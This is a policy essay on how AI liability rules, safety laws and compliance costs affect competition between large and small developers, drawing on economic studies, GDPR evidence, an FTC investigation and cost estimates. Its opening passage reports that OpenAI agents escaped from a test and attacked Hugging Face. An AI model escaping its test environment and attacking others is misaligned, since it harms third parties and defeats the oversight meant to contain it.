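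Sacks relies on product liability, which covers only things that a company sells or distributes. It might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the OpenAI agents that carried it out had escaped from a test. Negligence could cover that attack, and Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability partly because it also covers stolen models and systems that a company uses only internally.

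### Whether liability is easier on small firms

Damages grow with the harm a firm causes, whereas a safety report costs a small firm almost as much as a large one. A start-up whose writing tool hurts nobody owes no damages, and a company with a hundred million users has many more chances to hurt someone than one with a thousand. In principle, liability makes each firm pay for the danger it creates, which a revenue threshold cannot do.

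A lawsuit is expensive even for a firm that wins, though, and legal costs, like the cost of a safety report, are hardest on small firms. Axios reports that OpenAI was facing a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT in August 2026. Few start-ups could have afforded to defend that many. Insurance also has a fixed cost, because an insurer must study a model before it can price the risk, and it has few past AI disasters to go on.

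a16z concedes much of this. It notes that many start-ups have no in-house lawyer and warns that badly designed liability could produce a "liability cartel" of incumbents who can afford to fight in court. It therefore suggests capping damages, setting a time limit on claims and letting judges dismiss weak cases quickly. These measures would help small firms, but caps and time limits would also leave some victims unpaid, and then the cost of liability would no longer grow with the harm.

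### A $1 billion harm

A more serious problem arises when a firm could cause more damage than it is worth. Suppose two firms each release a system with a 1 percent chance a year of causing $1 billion of damage. One firm is worth $20 million and the other $500 billion. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would halve the risk. It is well worth buying, because it prevents $5 million of expected damage a year.

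| | Firm worth $20 million | Firm worth $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay after the disaster | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Share of their loss that victims recover | 2% | 100% |
| Payment as a share of the firm's worth | 100% | 0.2% |
| Expected damages per year, no safeguard | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Yearly saving from the safeguard, strict liability | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Yearly saving if the safeguard also proves reasonable care | $200,000 | $10 million |

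The large firm buys the safeguard and the small one does not. The small firm's owners lose everything once the damage reaches $20 million, so the other $980 million does not affect their decision. A negligence rule doubles the small firm's incentive to buy the safeguard, because a careful firm can escape liability, but the saving is still only a tenth of its cost. Liability is therefore weakest against small firms with dangerous systems, the opposite of the bias that compliance costs create.

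A big enough catastrophe puts the largest developers in the same position. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two releases. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has the same chance of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. He also worries that a developer awaiting judgment for a ruinous harm might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

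Congress could require developers to insure against the harm their systems might do. An insurer that charged only the expected loss would bill the small firm $10 million a year, or $5 million with the safeguard, and either premium would probably put it out of business. This is a high barrier to entry, but it would depend on the risk, since an equally small firm with a harmless system would pay very little. The insurer would also have to test the model to set the premium, so requiring insurance would bring back the examination of models that use-based regulation was meant to avoid.

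Insurance cannot compensate people for a harm that kills them. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* uses this argument to support licensing and testing before release.

### Proof, and the incentive not to look

Suppose the $1 billion harm is a cyberattack, and the attackers used the small firm's model to find a weakness and the large firm's agent to exploit it. A court blames both firms equally. a16z wants each defendant to pay only its own share, so the victims would collect $500 million from the large firm and $20 million from the small one, leaving $480 million unpaid. If each defendant were liable for the whole loss, the victims could recover all $1 billion, but the large firm would pay for the small firm's carelessness.

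Many victims would never get that far, because they could not show which models the attackers had used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it, but not what they do with downloaded weights. As Ramakrishnan points out, requiring proof of causation can therefore reward developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. American judges have sometimes relaxed this requirement, as in lawsuits over the drug DES, where they let plaintiffs recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. Courts might do something similar for AI, though nobody has reliable figures on who uses which open-weight model for what.

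Liability can also discourage a company from investigating its products. If its tests reveal a danger, a plaintiff can use the results to prove that the company knew. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test or disclose. Ramakrishnan finds the problem especially troubling for AI because the developers hold most of the expertise, and the public depends on them to discover the risks.

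### When rules on uses make systems less safe

A rule that binds only the companies using a model can let the model's maker spend less on safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this in a game with a regulator, a "generalist" that makes a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it, perhaps into a medical product. The regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies, which then agree how to split the revenue. The generalist builds the model, and the specialist can make it safer before selling it. In the simplest version their profits are:

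Generalist: δ × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here b₀ is the model's safety when the generalist hands it over, b₁ is the safety of the finished product, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, r is the revenue each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ determine what safety costs each company.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 of safety, the product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is less than the market already provides, the generalist stops spending on safety because it knows the specialist must meet the requirement or leave the market. The product's safety falls to 0.4, the generalist's profit rises to 0.2, and the specialist's drops to 0.04.

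Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, there is always some weak standard for the specialist that backfires, as long as both companies get part of the revenue. A standard at or above the unregulated level of safety cannot backfire. Standards for both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both companies would have gained by promising to invest more, but neither could rely on the other to keep the promise without a law that made it binding. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for regulation besides excluding rivals.

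The result depends heavily on the assumptions that customers pay more for safer products, so the companies provide some safety without any law, and that there is only one generalist, so the specialist cannot switch to a safer model. The analysis also assumes that the cost of safety rises with the square of the effort, that the regulator can measure safety as a single number, and that everyone who stays in the market obeys. It leaves out harm to outsiders. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose performance as well as safety. Weak standards for the specialist backfired there too, but the simulations did not use data from a real industry. In practice, competition between model makers would probably weaken the effect.

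The game models minimum standards, so it is a stronger argument against a safety rule that binds only hospitals than against liability, because an injured patient may be able to sue the developer as well as the hospital. a16z's presumption that users are liable would similarly shift the burden from developers to users, and could give developers the same reason to spend less on safety.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

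The FTC is investigating the leading developers under an existing ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which has no threshold for computing power or AI revenue. A series of incidents involving AI agents prompted the industry-wide investigation, which the agency disclosed on 30 September 2026, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had not brought a case against either company.

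Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, rejects the idea that AI agents "break loose" with desires of their own. He thinks a developer who tells a tool to do something should answer for the harm if the tool does it (The Straits Times, *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*). Two years earlier, he objected when the agency penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he argued that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that the FTC was stretching its authority by punishing the maker of a multipurpose tool for what others might do with it.

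These positions are compatible if the FTC pursues only developers whose own agents cause harm. But that would leave out misuse by customers, such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon.

The investigation shows that a government can act against the largest developers without a new statute for them to influence. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could also bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. But it began only after the incidents, and a neutral law doesn't guarantee neutral enforcement. The FTC chooses whom to investigate, and Anthropic, which has clashed repeatedly with the administration, expects disproportionate scrutiny. Dickinson lists biased enforcement among the hidden drawbacks of new technology laws, but officials can apply old laws selectively too.

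### Combining liability with rules before release

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing and that liability alone is not enough. He would keep negligence liability, add a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and give officials or independent experts the power to check the work. Legislators could also use liability to encourage testing. For example, a developer that injured someone might owe extra damages if it had not hired independent evaluators, and its directors might be personally liable after a catastrophe.

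Other proposals would limit liability for developers that accept oversight. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a "carrot" approach that gives companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. This would give companies a reason to accept oversight without compulsion. But if certification cost every developer about the same, large ones could easily afford it, while an uncertified start-up would remain open to suits that could ruin it. A victim of misuse might also be able to sue only a criminal who had no money to pay damages.

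Rules would be more neutral between makers if they kept liability in full and also required checks before release for any system that could do far more damage than its maker could pay for, because liability fails in those cases. A start-up with a tool for drafting marketing emails would not need the checks. The $20 million firm with the $1 billion hazard would need them, while the $500 billion firm with the same hazard would not. Anthropic's thresholds would treat the two firms the opposite way.

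## What regulation did to competition in other industries

The economists Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok looked across American industries for signs that regulation was holding back new firms and found none. But many people assume that strict rules strengthen incumbents in any industry. Klement writes in *Companies don't always oppose regulation* that more regulation and more concentrated markets go together in AI, banking and everywhere else. Reason predicted in June 2026 that AI rules would "ultimately fix the market in favor of the firms currently doing well".

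Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure competition by the number of sellers or by how secure the leaders' position is. A law can drive a third of the sellers out of a market without changing who leads it, or protect the leaders without changing the number of sellers.

### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what businesses may do with the personal data of people in the EU. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Small firms have no general exemption, so the GDPR shows what can happen when they too must follow a costly rule.

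Websites rely on outside suppliers to place advertisements, host videos and count visitors, and many of these suppliers handle personal data. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, through a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded each site's suppliers. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the sites' use of suppliers had dropped by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase.

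Concentration among suppliers rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so the sites' own choices probably caused it. A site that could be fined over a supplier's use of data has reason to prefer a well-known supplier. Exempting small suppliers from the law would not have solved this, because sites would still have worried about their own liability. A hospital that is liable for its chatbot might choose OpenAI over a start-up for the same reason.

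By the end of 2018, supplier use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, which regulators had criticised most. Supplier use in advertising had fallen by 24 percent and was still 6 percent below its earlier level, while concentration had risen by 25 percent and was still 6 percent above.

The law almost certainly caused the initial drop, since three quarters of it happened within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret because supplier use had been growing for more than a decade, and the law reached so many sites that Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have brought back their old suppliers once they saw the law wasn't being enforced. The data cover market shares but not prices, so they don't show whether Google or Facebook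 used its stronger position to charge more. Suppliers of privacy-compliance tools gained from the law, as use of their tools more than doubled.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports far larger losses. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store offered 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and about a third fewer a year later. The apps that left had made up only about 3.3 percent of usage, so most users would hardly have noticed.

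The fall in new apps may matter more. After the law took effect, 47 percent fewer apps entered each quarter, and the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Developers cannot easily tell which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages new apps also prevents many successful ones. Using a model that removes 47 percent of apps at random, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps. The loss would be about 13 percent if apps were much closer substitutes than the model assumes. The model also leaves out any privacy people gained.

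Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *Response* that the study probably overestimates how many apps the law drove out, because Google was clearing outdated, copied and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, and it had already been shrinking.

Janßen and colleagues admit that they lack a control group. About 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared within a year, as did 38 to 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either a law with worldwide effects or a purge by Google could produce that pattern. Apps that asked for sensitive data left at almost twice the rate of other apps, which fits the law better as an explanation, though Google was also removing apps that had no privacy policy.

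The evidence on new apps is stronger. Entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a purge by Google cannot explain, though a maturing market might. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. These answers are the most direct evidence that the GDPR deterred small developers, but they come only from developers who stayed in business. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but nobody has established by how much.

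### Which firms pay most

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) finds that the smallest firms spend the smallest share of their wage bills on compliance, not the largest, as they would if compliance were simply a fixed cost. The paper rates 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then uses a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate the share of each American firm's wage bill spent on such tasks between 2002 and 2014. The average was 1.3 percent on the narrowest definition and 3.3 percent on the broadest, which includes tax compliance. A Cato Institute summary of the research puts the 2014 total at between $79 billion and $239 billion in wages.

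The share of the wage bill spent on compliance is highest at firms with around 500 employees. Their share is 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1 percent, firms with 500 employees would spend 1.47 percent and the largest about 1.25 percent.

This pattern seems to have two causes. American law exempts small firms from many rules, but firms lose those exemptions as they grow. Very large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists, while a mid-sized firm has all the same duties but too little work to keep a specialist busy. Trebbi and colleagues also checked whether inspectors go easier on small firms, and found no evidence that this mattered.

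These figures are evidence against the idea that the smallest firms always bear the heaviest burden, but they don't rule out entrenchment. A firm with 500 employees bears the heaviest burden, and it may be just large enough to threaten the market leader. The estimates also exclude the initial cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and they cover only existing firms, so they would miss a founder who gave up after reading the regulations.

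### Staying below the line

An exemption for small firms gives them a reason to stay small. In France, a firm that hired its fiftieth employee took on several duties at once, including a works council, a health and safety committee and profit-sharing. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that they clustered just below 50 employees, with far more at 49 than at 50. The cluster looks smaller in other French payroll records, so some firms may have under-reported their staff.

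Garicano and his co-authors estimated that the duties cost about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their main estimate, the rules reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4 percent of GDP, mostly because French wages did not fall enough to absorb the cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 percent. Workers lost most, large firms lost a little and small firms gained, which is not what the entrenchment theory predicts. But some productive small firms stopped growing, and those are the firms most likely to challenge a leader.

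A firm might stop growing to avoid the cost of a rule that applies only above a certain size. Suppose an AI law applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and cost each of them the hypothetical $20 million a year used earlier. A company that keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs would earn $50 million just below the threshold. If it grew to $600 million in revenue, it would earn only $40 million after paying for compliance. It would need $700 million in revenue to earn $50 million again.

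This matters less the faster a company grows. At 5 percent a year, revenue would take about seven years to rise from $500 million to $700 million, and an owner might well decide against growing. If revenue doubled every year, the same rise would take about six months. Successful AI companies have often grown at close to the faster rate, so the French result is probably a poor guide to the most promising of them. It is a better guide to a specialised developer with steady sales.

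Legislators can soften the effect of a threshold by phasing in duties or giving a company time to adjust. Since the start of 2020, France has applied many of its duties only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. Five years would be far too long for a company with a dangerous model, but allowing a few months to hire staff and find an evaluator would add little risk if the most urgent tests applied immediately.

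### When a regulator can turn newcomers away

A regulator that controls entry can protect incumbents far more completely than compliance costs can. Between 1950 and 1974, the US airline board that Stigler described received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter scheduled domestic service, and it approved none of them. An applicant had to show that it was fit to run an airline and that "public convenience and necessity" required its flights. Existing airlines could oppose the application by arguing that the route already had enough service.

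The Civil Aeronautics Board also controlled fares, but only on flights that crossed state lines. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged roughly half as much as the regulated carriers for trips of similar length. Busy routes and good weather explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Congress opened the market in 1978, and many new airlines started up. A large number later failed or merged, and four companies now carry most domestic passengers, so ending the board's control did not guarantee lasting competition.

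A separate agency, the FAA, regulated safety, and Congress left its powers in place. The new airlines had to meet its standards before they could carry passengers, and many did. Strict prior approval can therefore coexist with open entry if the agency judges only whether an applicant is safe. The board shut newcomers out because it could also decide that the country had enough airlines.

Quality rules can even help a newcomer, because customers have little reason to trust a company they have never heard of. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display at the entrance, showing the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that a restaurant's revenue came to depend more on its hygiene. A new restaurant with an A could show customers on its opening day that it was clean, without the years an older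 competitor had spent earning its regulars' trust.

Jin and Leslie also reported a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but that finding has not held up, because Daniel Ho and two colleagues later found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The original study also did not measure whether more restaurants opened, so the benefit to newcomers is inferred from how customers behaved. The inference is still plausible, and it would apply to a small AI developer that could show a bank the same independent test results as Google.

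### Which firms lobby for regulation

When Congress debated giving the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the bill and its smaller rivals opposed it. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The economists Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger, who describe the case in ProMarket, think that large companies across the American economy similarly support regulation that their smaller rivals oppose.

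*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) presents a model in which a rule can raise a firm's cost per unit, its fixed costs or both. If the rule raises every firm's cost per unit by the same proportion, prices rise to match and no firm gains an advantage. (In Salop and Scheffman's model, the dominant firm could gain because the extra cost fell more heavily on its rivals.) If the rule adds a fixed cost, the least productive firms close. Their customers go to the survivors, and the largest survivors gain more from this than they spend on compliance. The model therefore predicts that large firms will lobby for rules that raise fixed costs and small firms will lobby against them, especially in concentrated industries.

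To test this, Macedoni and Weinberger needed to know which side each company was on, which is seldom clear from American lobbying reports. A report may contain the word "support" only because it appears in the title of a bill. They read and classified 3,086 reports themselves, used them to train a machine-learning program, and ran the program on 127,850 reports from 1999 to 2020. They then compared companies within the same sector and year.

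Larger companies were more likely to support stricter rules, and the link was stronger in concentrated industries. In the latest version of the research, described in ProMarket, a company at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The researchers also tested whether large companies support rules because they hope to shape them, to advertise their quality or to protect their reputations. Each of these motives sometimes went with support for regulation, but none explained the effect of size.

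The direction of this result is more believable than its size. In the main estimates of the 2024 version, a company with a hundred times the sales of another was less than one percentage point more likely to support regulation. The classification also looks unstable. The program classified 97 percent of the reports with a clear position as favouring stricter rules, compared with 79 percent of those that Macedoni and Weinberger classified by hand. Klement puts the share at about two thirds. Most reports stated no clear position, and the companies that hide their views may differ from those that state them. A lobbying report also cannot show whether a company backed a rule to hurt its rivals or because it thought the rule was right.

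Factors besides size also mattered. Companies with a lot of physical capital or debt tended to oppose regulation, particularly if they could not easily repurpose their equipment. Companies with products similar to their competitors' were also less likely to support it, perhaps because a weakened rival's customers could go to any of several similar firms. The leading AI developers are large and few, which should make them favour regulation. But their models are fairly close substitutes, and some of them have spent enormous sums on data centres, which should make them less inclined to support it. So the study does not give a clear prediction for AI, and the companies' split over SB 1047 and Massachusetts is not surprising.

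### Whether regulation explains the decline in start-ups

For several decades, new firms have made up a shrinking share of American businesses. Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested whether regulation had caused this by comparing industries with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries the regulations apply to. The decline was just as visible in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones, so they concluded that federal regulation was not a major cause.

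In 2019, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon studied whether new firms enter the industries where investors expect high profits, as they would in a healthy market. Firms did so until the late 1990s, but after that, entry was no longer related to expected profits. Gutiérrez and Philippon found that lobbying and regulation could explain this, but changes in technology could not. Regulation reduced the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, most of all in industries that spent heavily on lobbying.

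Both findings could be right, because regulation may hold small firms back in industries with powerful lobbies without explaining a decline that happened almost everywhere. The word counts are also crude, since a sentence that requires a warning label counts as much as one that bans operating without a licence. If only a few kinds of rule keep newcomers out, an average over all rules could easily hide their effect.

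Macedoni and Weinberger report in ProMarket that more businesses close in industries where regulation increases, and that small firms account for all of the extra closures. They say this does not prove that regulation caused the closures. Governments often tighten rules after a crisis, as they did with banks after 2008, and a crisis also puts weak firms out of business. This evidence falls well short of showing that regulation always favours large companies, or that it never does.

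### What makes a rule protect incumbents, and how AI differs

The airline board is the clearest case of entrenchment among these industries, and that entrenchment depended on officials being able to refuse applicants for reasons other than safety. An AI licence would carry the same risk if the agency could consider whether the market needed another developer, or if existing developers could object to a newcomer's application.

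Exempting existing products from a rule can also protect established companies. The 2009 tobacco law let companies go on selling cigarettes that had been on the market in February 2007, but a company with a newer product generally needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration to sell it. A law that exempted AI models already on sale would likewise protect the companies that had released them and leave any dangers in those models unaddressed.

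Two other warning signs are less obvious from the text of a law. Fixed costs that all begin when a company reaches a certain size can discourage it from growing, as in France. And if a law holds customers responsible for their suppliers, they may stick to the largest ones, as websites did under the GDPR. A public test result that any developer can earn would help reassure customers, provided small developers could get tested as quickly as large ones.

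None of these industries looks much like frontier AI. The studies of apps, websites and lobbying average over thousands of firms, whereas perhaps half a dozen companies are competing to build the most capable models. No statistical study could have predicted whether one of those companies would give up. Its exit would deprive customers of a major supplier, whereas the loss of a million little-used apps did limited harm to existing users.

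Compliance costs also matter less to frontier AI developers than they did to app developers, because training a frontier model is already so expensive. The lessons from small firms apply more directly to companies that build cheaper models or sell products based on another company's model.

The leaders in AI also change quickly. The airlines that the board protected in 1938 still dominated American aviation forty years later, whereas Anthropic was founded in 2021 and was one of the two leading developers by 2026. Fast turnover might make a rule's effect on competition short-lived, as it mostly was with the GDPR. But it also makes delay more harmful, because a model that waits six months for permission may be out of date by the time it goes on sale. A legislature that wants newcomers to reach the frontier should worry more about how long an agency can hold up a model than about the cost of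 paperwork.

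## What AI safety rules cost developers of different sizes

Judging how far a safety law favours large developers requires knowing what it costs to obey. Published estimates for AI run from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand dollars a year, and spending plans for one kind of evaluation reach hundreds of millions. The figures vary mostly because people counted different things.

### High-risk uses in Europe

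The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that assesses students. Working for the European Commission in late 2020, CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies estimated the cost of complying. One large item was a quality management system, the written procedures and records by which a company controls how it designs and tests a product. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) gives €193,000 to €330,000 for setting one up and €71,400 a year for maintaining it.

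Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* made headlines with the estimate in its title. It also predicted that a small firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had probably applied its estimate of a 17 percent compliance cost to all spending on AI, although its study assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. Counting only those systems reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17 percent figure also assumed that a company was not already doing any of the required work. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites both the 17 percent and the €400,000.

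Mueller had a better case on quality management. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out of their estimate because most companies making AI systems supposedly had such procedures already. Mueller included it. Either choice can be right, depending on the firm. An established maker of medical devices has the procedures and pays little extra, while a start-up has to build them from nothing. That difference in cost matters more for competition than the total cost for Europe.

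Later estimates for a single firm or system are of similar size. Germany's Federal Statistical Office calculated in 2024 that a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues against the rules, puts the cost for a firm of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000 initially, then up to €150,000 a year. *Making digital regulation work* puts the cost of following the Act's technical standards at from about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized firms. The trade body DIGITALEUROPE estimates a cost of €3.3 billion a year for companies as a whole (Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*).

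On the German figures, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 12 percent of a year's revenue to start complying and 2 percent a year after that. This heavy burden comes from a rule about uses, a kind of rule many people favour because they expect it to be easier on small firms. These costs are still forecasts. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products (Pala 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

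### General-purpose models

The most detailed estimate for developers of general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which prices the European Parliament's version of the rules, the strictest then under negotiation. Testing a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cost €362,500, assuming five extra staff work on it for three months at San Francisco salaries. Testing would take about a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. An outside evaluation would cost between €101,162 and €410,201, and documentation and quality management would cost €360,000 whatever the size of the model.

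| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest model takes 33 times the investment of the smallest but only 1.7 times the compliance spending, so compliance is nearly a fixed cost.

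The Future Society, which wants stricter rules, calls these costs negligible. Its estimate assumes generous salaries, but other choices make the percentages look small. It divides the compliance costs by the price of buying all the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model with 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions of euros. If training cost €30 million, the same compliance work would add about 3 percent. The estimate also assumes that the developer already employs a red team, people who attack a model to find its faults. OpenAI does, but a newcomer might have to hire one.

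The table leaves out the cost of security. Anthropic's June framework would require a programme to protect the weights, training hardware and development process from outsiders and disloyal staff, including regular tests in which people try to break in. That could easily cost more than all the testing and paperwork in the table. The EU's code of practice for these models gives no cost figure either, saying only that work on systemic risks deserves significant time and resources.

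### American laws

No comparable estimate seems to exist for SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows what such an estimate would have to include. California gives a developer 15 days to report a safety incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. A company can meet California's deadline with its ordinary staff, but it probably needs someone on call at weekends to meet New York's. New York also requires developers to register.

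Fines with fixed caps also weigh more heavily on small companies. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for repeat violations. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 minutes and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply, but a small company could not take that risk. Anthropic proposed penalties that scale with worldwide revenue, which would treat the two more equally.

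The closest official American estimate is for a narrower rule, which the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of advanced models to report to the department every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At about $100 an hour, a lawyer's wage in a similar Californian estimate, that is about $33,000 a year per company.

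Three trade groups told the department that this was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first year's hours, and they answered 280, 380 and 1,140. This is weak evidence because chatbots have no experience filling in the form, but even the highest answer comes to only about $115,000. Official estimates can also be unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

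Small firms may also pay more for each hour of the same work. California's economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours and cost $6,768, assuming a company's own staff did it at $56.40 an hour. A firm without such staff would have to hire a consultant. At $148 an hour, the rate Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the same assessment would cost $17,760.

### The price of outside evaluation

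In September 2026 Anthropic hired Accenture, a consulting company, to provide some of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. The American Conservative misread this planned investment as a $1 billion payment from Anthropic to Accenture over five years.

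Spread evenly, Anthropic's share is $200 million a year, several hundred times the highest price in The Future Society's estimate. That estimate covers a review of a single finished model, while Anthropic's money pays for evaluators who stay inside the company and for building up their profession. METR, the non-profit evaluator that Sacks criticised, was discussing joining the scheme at its own expense, so its work has no market price. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei wants, the cost to each developer would probably lie somewhere between the two figures, a range too wide to be much help in drafting a law.

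### Compliance beside the cost of training

A frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and may cost $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion. A compliance bill of $10 million would be 2 percent of the cost of a $500 million programme and 0.5 percent of the cost of a $2 billion one. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act covers developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so the same bill would be at most 0.3 percent of their average annual spending.

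Almost any reporting duty is cheap for the leading developers, but smaller developers have less room to absorb the cost. *SB 53 FAQs* estimates that a training run at California's compute threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, and a reporting duty that cost $10 million a year would add noticeably to that.

### How an exemption moves the burden

The burden of a rule, as a share of a firm's revenue, is

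burden = F ÷ R + v

where F is the fixed cost per year, R is yearly revenue, and v is the cost per dollar of revenue of duties that grow with activity, such as investigating users' reports of incidents. If v is about the same for everyone, the whole difference between firms comes from F ÷ R. The table below is only an illustration. It sets F at $10 million and leaves v out.

| Yearly revenue | Burden if the rule covers everyone | Burden if firms below $500 million are exempt |
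|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 200% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $30 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

An exemption spares the start-up the entire cost, which would otherwise force it to close. The challenger with $600 million in revenue is then at the greatest disadvantage, with a burden 50 times the leader's. Because the challenger is the company most likely to take customers from the leader, an exemption that protects start-ups can still protect incumbents. In the American payroll data that Trebbi and colleagues analysed, mid-sized firms also bore the heaviest burden.

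The disadvantage may still be small. Losing $10 million would hurt the challenger, which could otherwise hire about 20 well-paid researchers, but a company that needs hundreds of millions of dollars for its next model will seldom fail for lack of $10 million. The size of the disadvantage depends on F. If F were $1 million, close to The Future Society's estimate for one model, the challenger would pay 0.17 percent of its revenue. If F were the $200 million a year that Anthropic plans to invest in embedded evaluation, it would pay 33 percent. A $500 million threshold that does no harm in a reporting law could therefore ruin challengers in a law that required embedded evaluators on that scale.

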